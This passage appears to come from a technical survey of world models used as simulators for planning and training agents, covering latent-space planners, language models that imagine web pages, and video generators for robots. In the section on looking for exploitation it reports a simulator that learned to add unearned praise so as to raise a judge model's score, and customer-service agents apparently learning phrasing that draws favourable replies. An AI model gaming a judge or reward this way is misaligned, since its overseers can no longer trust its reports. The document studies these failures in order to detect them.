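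The table covers all thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, with success rates for a single plan. (For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the average plan and the success rates to a sampled one.)

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
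| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
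| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate and lowered success in five of the other six. In the cases the researchers timed, it added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Wall with DINO-WM, it did better than a penalty on ensemble disagreement, which reached 61%, and checking individual actions, which reached 64%. With replanning, it raised success on Cube from 70% to 81% but made almost no difference on Wall, where replanning already worked.

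Finding out whether a planner needs the check requires executing its plans. The researchers also chose the weight of the penalty by trying four values on about 50 separate problems per task, so that choice depends on trials in the real environment, as the choice of temperature did for the Doom agent. A longer search may also make the check less protective. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

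### Two speeds in the training data

Much of the trouble on Wall came from an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the positions stored with the images change by only one. The model learned both speeds, so its prediction error on test data looked normal. But the positions it predicted changed by only half the distance the agent actually moved. In the one-dimensional example, a planner with this error would choose five actions of 2 to cover a distance of 10, and the agent would travel 20.

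When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions reached 42% success, though on a smaller set of 50 problems. CEM's 52% adversarial rate was therefore largely due to the search exploiting a labelling mistake. This mistake doesn't explain the adversarial rates of 47% on Reacher and 16% on Cube, which have their own training data.

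The round-trip check reached 76% on Wall without the corrected positions, but an error can pass the check if the actions can still be recovered from the predicted states. The predictor receives the action as an input, so its predicted states may clearly encode the action in a way that has little to do with the action's real effect. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for this by training one network to infer actions from real transitions and another to infer them from predicted ones, then testing each network on both kinds. For some models, the network trained on predicted transitions recovered actions easily from those transitions but failed on real ones.

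The network in the round-trip check is trained on real transitions, so it avoids this problem. It could still miss a false prediction about an object. If the model correctly predicts the arm's motion but wrongly predicts that the cube moves with it, the network may be able to recover the actions from the arm's motion alone.

### Learning from missed grasps

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) introduces RP1, a neural network that learns how to improve plans. It receives a plan, its estimated cost and the gradient, and returns a better plan. RP1 trains inside a frozen world model. When Sommer and Schilling examined its failures in the Cube task, they found that the world model, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed.

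A better search can't fix this, so Sommer and Schilling corrected the model. They ran the planner in the simulator, trained the model further on the results, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. Success on nearby goals rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, a similar model. A robot that does nothing scores 56% on this test, because the cube often starts close enough to its target. As a share of the possible improvement over doing nothing, the results rose from 83% to 89% with LeWM and from 67% to 85% with PLDM. False grasps became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling could not say when the planner would start exploiting the model's errors again.

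This method resembles the retraining on executed plans that did not improve gradient search on PushT and Wall. One possible reason for the different results is that RP1 also relearned how to plan in the corrected model, while gradient search started afresh on every problem and could find new errors each time. The tasks also differed, and a missed grasp is a specific mistake that is easy to see from a few failures.

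*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model while the robot is working, whereas ordinary replanning leaves the model's mistakes in place. After each block of actions, the program compares the predicted state with the observed one, adjusts a few layers of the model by one gradient step, and plans again.

Adaptation helped most when the model had seen little relevant data. In a version of PushT with only 1,000 training recordings, success rose from 28% to 61%. With gradient search in unfamiliar mazes, it rose from 53% to 66%. On ordinary PushT, success using DINO-WM and CEM rose from 87% to 90%, which is within the variation between test runs. The method needs at least one executed step to learn from, so it can't prevent a first action that does serious damage.

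### Judging plans instead of optimising them

A model may be accurate enough to compare plans but still work poorly for revising them by gradient search, because the search can raise a plan's score either by improving the plan or by changing it in ways the model overrates.

*CriticJEPA* tested this on AntMaze, using a frozen three-level world model whose upper levels choose intermediate goals and whose lowest level chooses actions. Gradient search reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0 in its first 10 steps. After 90 steps, it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. In a second test, the researchers took eight plans from each of three sources at 300 saved moments in the simulator, and compared the model's ranking of the plans with the results of executing them.

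| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picked the best plan | Real error of the plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a trained generator | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the optimised plans was no better than chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because each optimised plan was already the best one found in its own search, and their predicted errors probably differed less than those of the other plans. The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those actions led to worse results because they were chosen without regard to the goal.

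The CriticJEPA planner uses a generator trained on recordings to propose actions that lead from one state to a later one. It generates many proposals for a new goal, improves each with a few gradient steps, and uses the world model to select one. A penalty keeps each plan close to the original proposal. Across three world models, gradient search alone succeeded in 67.6% of AntMaze episodes. Selecting among proposals without gradient steps succeeded in 78.7%, and adding five steps raised this to 89.1%, with 26 times less computation than gradient search alone. In a test with one model, success rose from 84.0% with no steps to 94.7% with two, but was 90.7% with 20.

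Part of the success is due to the generator. On Cube, a single proposal succeeded every time, so using the world model to choose among proposals added nothing. On AntMaze, where a single proposal succeeded only 44.7% of the time, the choice made a large difference.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports a similar result with proposals from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. On sixteen manipulation tasks, the network succeeded 65% of the time by itself and 77% when a world model chose among eight of its proposals. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because none of the proposals were useful.

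### Failures with a perfect model

Goal-image planners sometimes fail even without prediction errors. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator and let the planner look five steps ahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at the longer distance, so better predictions would hardly have helped there.

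The planner scores plans by how close they come to the target, which can mislead it. To pick up an object, a gripper may first have to move away from the object's destination, which worsens the score. And if the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad plans can finish at similar distances from it. Short rollouts limit accumulated model errors, but here they left the planner without information it needed. With the learned model and replanning, extending the rollout from 5 to 30 steps raised success from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Five-step rollouts with intermediate targets five steps apart reached 76%, but those targets came from an expert's run of the same episode.

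Distance between latent states can also be misleading when the model predicts accurately. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction does not determine which of two goals is closer. Suppose one goal differs from the current state by (3, 0) and another by (0, 2), so the second is closer. A model that stores the second coordinate at three times the scale can predict just as accurately, but in that model the second goal differs by (0, 6), so the first is closer.

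One alternative is to learn an estimate of how many steps remain. With LeWM, this estimate raised CEM's success on distant goals from 13% to 73% in TwoRoom, where two points on either side of a wall look close together. But it lowered CEM's success on Reacher from 99% to 88%, and it adds another learned network whose errors the planner can exploit.

A planner's success also depends on when in the plan it measures the distance to the goal. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang note that a replanning agent usually scores the end of its plan, although it executes only the first part before planning again. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part restored performance on PushT and TwoRoom, but not in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the agent has to move away from the goal first. There, planning with the best single-number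 score succeeded in 26.5% of episodes, while planning through intermediate waypoints succeeded in 79% to 93%.

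## Language models as simulators for web and text agents

Agents that operate websites can plan in words, without the picture of the result that a goal-image planner needs. Someone shopping for a waterproof jacket under $80 usually doesn't have such a picture. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, has learned from so many descriptions of web pages that it can often describe what a click would do on a site it was never trained on. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a planner called WebDreamer around this ability. Their main reason was that an agent can't safely try every option on a real website, because many actions, such as placing an order, can't be undone.

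### Imagining the page before clicking

At each step, WebDreamer goes through four stages:

1. The language model proposes several actions, then filters out those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, it describes how the page would change.
3. It rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several simulations and ratings.
4. The agent executes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

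This is model predictive control with sentences in place of latent states.

Suppose the shop has a search box and a link to "Jackets". For the link, the model predicts a page of jackets with a "waterproof" filter, because many shops have one, but this shop doesn't. For the search box, it predicts a mixture of jackets, sprays and phone cases. Over five simulations, the link is rated on track every time and averages 0.5, while the search is rated on track three times and averages 0.3. The agent clicks the link and finds 400 jackets with no way to narrow them down.

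The mistake wastes one step, because the agent can replan from the real page. It would be worse if the agent clicked "Buy now" expecting an order review page, and the site charged the card immediately.

Looking two steps ahead, the model can simulate ticking the invented filter and finding suitable jackets, which raises the link's score to 1. But it can also invent the same filter on the search results page, and then both actions score 1. Gu and colleagues found this kind of failure when they extended the horizon from one step to two or three. The model simulated helpful actions that its predicted pages did not offer, so every plan looked roughly right and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. Simulating two or three steps still worked better than acting without simulation, but simulating one step worked best.

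### What planning with simulated pages gains

The table gives success rates on three sets of web tasks. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, rated the imagined results in every version of WebDreamer. Dreamer-7B is the small model Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million web interactions.

| Planner | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100) | Mind2Web-Live (104) |
|---|---|---|---|
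| No simulation | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o simulates | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B simulates | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B simulates | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2% | – | – |

With GPT-4o, simulation helped on all three benchmarks, though the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks. The untrained small model helped on only one. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly, without simulating their results, most of the gain disappeared. Tree search did slightly better than simulation on VisualWebArena, whose sites run on the researchers' own computers and can be reset, but it took four to five times as long.

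WebDreamer compares very few actions, which limits the optimizer's curse. With three equally good actions and independent errors, the highest-scoring action is overrated by only about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Success fell when Gu and colleagues removed the first-stage filter, which made the planner simulate more actions. This is consistent with irrelevant actions sometimes winning because the model overrated them, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

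Better simulation does not always lead to better decisions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of the environment where they could try out actions. The tasks included grid puzzles, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. On average, most agents did slightly worse with the copy than without it, and only the GPT-5 models were an exception. Some agents hardly ever used the copy, and others misread the results. These agents had to decide when to simulate and what to conclude, whereas WebDreamer's program simulates every candidate action and picks the one with the highest score.

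### When one model simulates and judges

In the version that uses GPT-4o throughout, the same network predicts the nonexistent filter and evaluates whether the page containing it is a good sign. The prompt includes a warning that predicted changes may not match the real site and an instruction to mark unreasonable ones as failures. This can catch a page that contradicts itself, but it is unlikely to catch the filter, because the regularity in the training data that led the model to predict a filter also makes the filter look reasonable. Dreamer's reward head also takes the model's own predicted states as input, but it was at least trained on recorded rewards from the same environment.

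Using a second model as the judge may help if its errors differ from the simulator's. Success was slightly lower when Dreamer-7B simulated and GPT-4o judged than when GPT-4o did both, but this comparison also changed the simulator, so it doesn't show whether using a separate judge helps.

These planners also lack the usual warning signal, ensemble disagreement, because training several large language models for this purpose would be extremely expensive. There is no standard substitute. WebDreamer's repeated simulations all come from one network, so comparing them shows how much its predictions vary but not which errors it makes consistently. If it mistakenly predicts the filter in all five simulations, they agree and the error goes undetected.

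Even with several models, someone would have to define disagreement between texts. "A menu for narrowing the results appears" and "the sidebar shows filters" can describe the same page, while "in stock" and "not in stock" differ by one word, which determines whether an agent should buy. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that closely matching the real text does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision on the predicted page. *Not All Errors Matter* measured the same kind of gap between prediction accuracy and decisions in a gridworld.

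### How accurate the simulators are

In an early test, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the next state in 31 text games (*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*). When something in the game changed, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It predicted the direct effects of actions, such as a tap turning on, more accurately (up to 77.1%) than the changes that then happened by themselves, such as a cup in the sink filling (up to 49.7%). If each step has an independent 59.9% chance of being right, a ten-step simulation would be entirely correct less than 1% of the time.

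Training language models on recorded interactions has since made them much more accurate in simple environments. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of recorded episodes per environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, its prediction of the next state was exactly right 99.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the best general model given three examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 79.1% and 66.1%.

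Li and colleagues also let seven agents act inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed the same actions in the real environments, meaning the programs that the model imitates. The table gives average success rates.

| Environment | Agent acts in the real environment | Agent acts in the model | Actions from the model, replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
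| TextWorld, text adventures | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much the model overestimated the agents' success. It is small except in TextWorld, where one weak agent succeeded every time in the model but only 69% of the time on replay. The main problem in WebShop was that agents did worse in the model than in the real shop. These errors are ordinary prediction errors, because nobody had trained or selected the agents for success inside the model.

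Open-ended environments remain harder. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, compares models' predictions with the real responses of seven kinds of software, including command lines, phones and search engines. A judge model with access to the real response scored each prediction out of 100. The best simulator, which the team trained for this task, averaged 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. On web search no model exceeded 37.8, since a simulator would have to know the current contents of the web. These scores are a judge's ratings rather than percentages of correct predictions, so they can't be compared with the figures for text games.

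### Training agents in simulated environments

A language model can also replace the environment during reinforcement learning, as Dreamer's world model does. The agent may then take many thousands of simulated steps, and each policy update favours whatever behaviour the simulator rewards. The agent therefore has far more opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors than when it only chooses among a few clicks.

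*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system, DreamGym. Its simulator is an 8-billion-parameter language model that receives the task, the history so far and similar recorded episodes. It generates reasoning, then the next page and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The same model also generates new tasks, based on those where the agent's results vary most. The variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p is p(1 − p), so a task scores 0.25 if the agent completes it half the time and 0 if the agent always completes it. This may accidentally offer some protection against exploitation, because a trick that always earned the reward would make its task less likely to be used as a basis for new ones, although a trick that worked half the time would make its task more likely to be used.

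The table gives real success rates for one of the agents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena, realistic websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulated steps only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Much of what the agent learned in simulation therefore worked in the real environment, and a little real practice afterwards helped further. The simulator had learned from recorded real interactions, so the result in the second row also depends on real data. Chen and colleagues write that agents trained purely in simulation exceeded 30% success on WebArena, but the results they report range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

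*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a similar system, Simia. When an agent calls a tool, the simulator looks for the answer in a reference conversation. If it finds none, it is told to "generate reasonable results", which creates a loophole. Suppose an agent looks up a meeting that isn't in the calendar. The simulator may invent one, and the agent may earn its reward without learning to handle an empty result. Even so, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), agents trained in Simia's simulation did better on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, than agents trained in the real environment. The survey suggests that simulated responses are more consistent. It also lists "hallucination drift" as a recurring failure, in which the agent explores states that the simulator's training didn't cover and the responses stop resembling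 any real environment.

The Qwen team reduced this freedom by giving the simulator a script. In tool-use tasks, the script specified the hidden contents of databases, the errors to introduce and the final state that counted as success. Training with the script raised an agent's success rate on MCPMark, a benchmark with real tools, from 21.5% to 33.8%. Training without it raised the rate to only 24.6%, and slightly lowered the agent's success rate on a second benchmark.

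For web search, the team invented fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows. They computed the correct answers from the database, so a lenient simulator can't change them. On real searches, the trained agent's score for filling in tables of facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained on a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early stretch of training.

### Looking for exploitation

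*Qwen-AgentWorld* raises the possibility that agents gain by exploiting the simulator, and says that tests in real environments eliminate this concern. Those tests show that training helped overall, but they don't rule out exploitation, because an agent whose success rate rose by 40 points in the simulator and only 12 in real environments would also pass them.

The search agents adapted to a peculiarity of their simulator. Its script required it to leave full answers out of the search results, so the agents learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. Agents trained on the live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real results often contained enough information to answer the question. The Qwen team wanted the extra thoroughness, and it transferred well. But with reinforcement learning, the agents would have adapted just as readily to an unhelpful peculiarity.

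The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trained customer-service agents on simulated customers. The database was real software, and the reward depended on its final contents, so the agents could exploit only the customer. One agent trained with a customer model at temperature 0.1, which makes the customer's replies predictable, and another trained with one at temperature 1.0. The low-temperature agent earned higher rewards in training. Its score on retail tasks stayed high with the original customer, but when a different language model played the customer, the score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent's score held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent had also benefited from a more random simulator.

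The fall shows that continued training made the agent worse with a simulated customer it had not trained on. *LOGIGEN* attributes this to the agent learning phrasing that draws out extra hints or favourable replies. Ordinary overfitting to one customer's style could also cause the fall. The test used another simulated customer instead of people.

In a second demonstrated case, the Qwen team was training its simulator against a judge model when the simulator began adding praise to its predictions, such as a note that an operation had completed successfully with every field correct. The praise raised the score without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on program checks and giving no credit for praise where the judge could compare exact content. This was reward hacking of a judge, with no agent involved. Such a simulator might also report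 failed actions to agents as successful, but this is conjecture.

There is also some evidence against exploitation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied a model that learned to find loopholes in systems of rules, using a simulator to predict what each plan would do. To check whether the model had merely learned the simulator's biases, the researchers asked it to pick the higher-scoring plan in each of 441 pairs, which it couldn't do reliably. This evidence is weak, because reinforcement learning can reinforce a trick that the model can't identify when asked.

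Other warnings are plausible but rest on argument rather than measurement. *EnvSimBench* (2026) argues that agents trained in a hallucinated environment would optimise corrupted rewards. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) argues that an agent could win approval from a simulated user who agrees with its mistakes.

### A test that would settle it

None of these studies follows an agent's success in both a fully simulated environment and the real one over the same training run. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) made the basic comparison for a walking robot, using learned simulators trained on recordings that contained no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator.

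For a web agent, researchers could save the policy at regular intervals, let each version act in the simulator, and replay its actions on a real site that can be reset. The judge would rate both the simulated and the real result, and a program would check whether the task was really done. The gap between simulated and real success then splits into two parts:

(judge's rating of the simulated result − judge's rating of the real result) + (judge's rating of the real result − true success).

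If the three averages were 80%, 60% and 45%, the simulator's false pages would account for 20 points and the judge's leniency for 15. The 15 points can include errors that the judge shares with the simulator. For example, if the simulator invents an order confirmation and the judge accepts both that page and the real page without one, the whole error is counted as the judge's leniency.

Ordinary prediction error would produce some gap between simulated and real success even before training. Exploitation would widen that gap, and the clearest sign would be simulated success rising while real success fell. Running each version of the agent in a second, separately trained simulator would help show whether it had learned to exploit the first simulator's errors. For a planner such as WebDreamer, which doesn't train a policy, the equivalent test would be to raise the number of candidate actions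 from three to thirty or more and execute the highest-scoring one each time, as the experiments on Wall executed the current plan after every round of CEM.

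## Video generators as simulators for robots

A robot that acts on camera images needs a simulator that produces images, unlike the text simulators used for web agents. Video generators, which are networks trained on huge collections of clips to produce realistic video, can simulate what a robot's camera would see after further training on robot recordings. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft inside a model of this kind. Robotics researchers use video generators to test, guide and train vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into movements.

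### How a video model becomes a simulator

An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip from a text prompt or a first image, but a simulator has to respond to each action as the robot takes it. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. The policy receives the latest frames and chooses a block of eight actions. The video model takes these actions and the last four frames, and generates the next eight frames. The policy uses those frames to choose its next block of actions, and so on until the episode ends.

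After the first block, the model works from its own output, so errors can build up. Zhu and colleagues added a little noise to the input frames during training, which made the model more robust to its own errors.

Generated video comes without a reward, so a judge has to decide whether the robot succeeded. The judge may be a person, a vision-language model, or a small classifier trained on recorded successes and failures.

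### Ranking finished policies

The least demanding use is to compare policies already trained elsewhere. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras, given its planned poses. The team ran eight policies on five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

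The simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated with them. A constant error, such as predicting every success rate ten points too low, doesn't change the ranking.

The team measured ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation. A policy's violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The score is the average violation across all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. The violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the score is 0.067.

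In a harder test, the team edited the first image to add unfamiliar objects, toys or a coloured background, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to handle would hurt performance most and stray toys least. The ranking score was 0.06 and the correlation with real success was 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The simulator also exposed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same when the team staged the scene with props.

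This use leaves little room for model exploitation. The policies had not been trained in the simulator, and the highest-scoring of eight equally good policies would be overrated by only about 1.4 standard deviations. The simulator did make mistakes when the robot touched small objects. In one clip, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### Choosing among proposed actions

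A video model can also help a robot decide what to do next. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a loop much like WebDreamer's. A proposal policy suggests several plans, and a video model generates the outcome of each, whereas WebDreamer uses a language model for that step.

The table gives results when a vision-language model proposed the plans. The last column shows results for the best video model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on actions and observations from the same kind of environment.

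| Task | No video model | Best fine-tuned video model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| Finding the place shown in a picture | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gain in moving objects is about four episodes out of 200, and video models without the extra training gave no gain. Predicting how a room looks from another angle is easier than predicting what happens when a gripper touches an object. When the proposal policy was much weaker, the video model raised the arm's success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%. All these tests took place in conventional simulators, so they don't show how well the choices would work on a real robot.

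In the recognition task, raising the average number of generated futures from 3 to 11 per episode increased one model's success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%. Eleven is far fewer than the 9,000 evaluations of a typical CEM planner, so this result is little evidence of what a more extensive search would find.

### Training on generated video

Reinforcement learning depends most on the simulator's accuracy, because every update favours behaviour that succeeds in the generated video. Zhu and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations, then recorded its attempts at the task. They used these recordings to fine-tune the video model and to train a classifier that detects success.

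The policy was then trained only in generated video. From one starting image, the program generates a group of rollouts and gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. This method, GRPO, needs no learned value function, so the fault in value learning that Sims and colleagues found cannot occur.

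On four tasks in a conventional simulator, which stood in for the real world, average success rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts per task, and to 57.6% with 1,280. Direct reinforcement learning with 1,280 attempts per task reached 37.1%. On a real robot that had to fit a square block over a peg with 5 millimetres to spare, success rose from 53% to 70%, a difference of five trials out of 30 that could be due to chance.

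*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from real robots. Its video model predicts several camera views at once. The team trained the model on 120 real attempts at each of six tasks, then trained a single policy in generated video without collecting more data. The policy succeeded in 67 of 120 real trials (55.8%), with 20 trials per task, up from 47 (39.2%).

They also compared training in generated video with training directly in the simulator that the video model imitates. The table gives success rates from random starting positions on two tasks.

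| Training | Adjusting a bottle | Clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Directly in the simulator, limited practice | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| In generated video | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Directly in the simulator, unlimited practice | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The errors in the generated video therefore cost the policy at most a few percentage points on these short tasks.

Zhou and colleagues checked the video model against reality by running two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 trials in the model and 120 on the robot for each pair. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.97. Some of this agreement may come from differences between the tasks, since a hard task would lower success in both. The correlation can also be high when the model overestimates every policy's success rate.

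### Three kinds of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for video that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, distinguish three kinds, which arise at different stages of the model:

- **Misperceiving the scene.** The encoder and decoder distort the image before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
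- **Ignoring the action.** The model generates a likely future that hardly depends on what the agent does. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between recordings. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- **Drifting away from reality.** Over many steps, the video comes to include impossible events. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

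Hansen and Wang trained a video model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks and found that its hallucinations were concentrated in situations with few recordings. They tested three measures as warning signs of hallucination. For the first, they decoded a predicted latent state into an image, encoded the image again and measured how much the latent state had changed. For the second, they measured how much the prediction shifted during the final stages of generating a frame. For the third, they generated the same step several times from different random noise and compared the results. They divided each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three even when the prediction is correct.

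Each sign's rank correlation with the quality of the generated video was about 0.80 in absolute value, across 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on. But these sequences were recordings, and errors are harder to catch when behaviour has been optimised against the model. The third sign also shares a weakness with WebDreamer's repeated simulations, because all the samples come from one network.

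Hansen and Wang's first remedy was to sample every task equally often, because the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the training frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. This improved all three signs and made predictions depend more on the actions.

The second remedy was to collect new data where the model was likely to hallucinate. The program generated several possible futures, picked the one with the strongest warning sign and carried out its actions in the environment. Fifty such recordings for each of ten new tasks raised a CEM planner's score from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert recordings raised it to 0.362. Each score is based on only 30 episodes, and the model was small (350 million parameters).

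### Sharper pictures and worse plans

In the same experiment, fine-tuning on some of the new recordings improved the model's pictures but made planning worse. When the agent in the recordings did nothing, fine-tuning raised a standard measure of image accuracy from 17.2 to 34.7 decibels, roughly a fifty-fold fall in squared pixel error, but the planner's score fell from 0.276 to 0.163. The model had learned what the new tasks looked like but had few examples of what actions do in them.

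Visual quality is a poor guide to a simulator's accuracy because the details that decide success often take up little of the image. A 20-by-20-pixel cup fills less than 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel frame. If the gripper misses but the video shows the cup rising anyway, almost every pixel may still be right. The same objective mismatch led the Doom agent's encoder to reproduce bricks but miscount monsters.

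Zhang and colleagues found that success in the recognition task depended more on how well the video followed the commanded actions than on how good it looked. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly recommends judging a video model by whether it ranks policies correctly and leads to good decisions.

### When every action seems to work

A model that ignores actions is especially harmful if most of its training data show success. *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, includes a recording of a robot failing to lift a milk carton. A video model drew the carton perfectly but showed a clean lift, even though the instruction stated that the attempt would fail.

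Suppose a careful grasp succeeds 90% of the time on a real robot and a careless one 30%, but the video model shows both succeeding 90% of the time. The model would rank a careful policy and a careless one equally. A planner using it to compare actions would choose between the two grasps arbitrarily. Training in the model would reward both grasps equally, so the policy could become careless without losing reward. Any irrelevant detail that slightly raised the rate of imagined success would then influence the policy more than the quality of its grasp does.

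Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a released model that predicts both future images and a value for success. On one group of simulated tasks, the model gave successful actions an average value of 0.603 and failing ones 0.601. It rated 79% of the failures above 0.5.

They also explain why ordinary training allows this. If every recording shows the gripper closing firmly and the cup rising, a model can fit the data by learning that cups rise. More generally, if the recordings contain only one action for each situation, then for any model that uses the action, some model that ignores it fits the data equally well. Nothing in such data prevents a trained network from ignoring actions, though this doesn't prove that it will.

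### False frames and lenient judges

A policy can gain a false reward when the video shows a success that would not really happen, or when the judge accepts a video that shows a failure. The calculation proposed for web agents separates these two errors by rating simulated and real results with the same judge.

Researchers have found errors in generated video by carrying out the same actions on real robots. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a robot arm dropped a cup that the generated video showed it still holding. Zhou and colleagues compared generated and real attempts at each stage of a phone-packing task. Videos generated from the beginning of the task increasingly overestimated the robot's success rate at later stages, and objects in them drifted or disappeared.

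*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that rewards computed from inaccurate video are especially unreliable when the robot almost succeeds, and trains the video model to predict success together with the frames. This may make the success predictions more accurate, but because one network produces both the frames and the reward, the same error can affect both.

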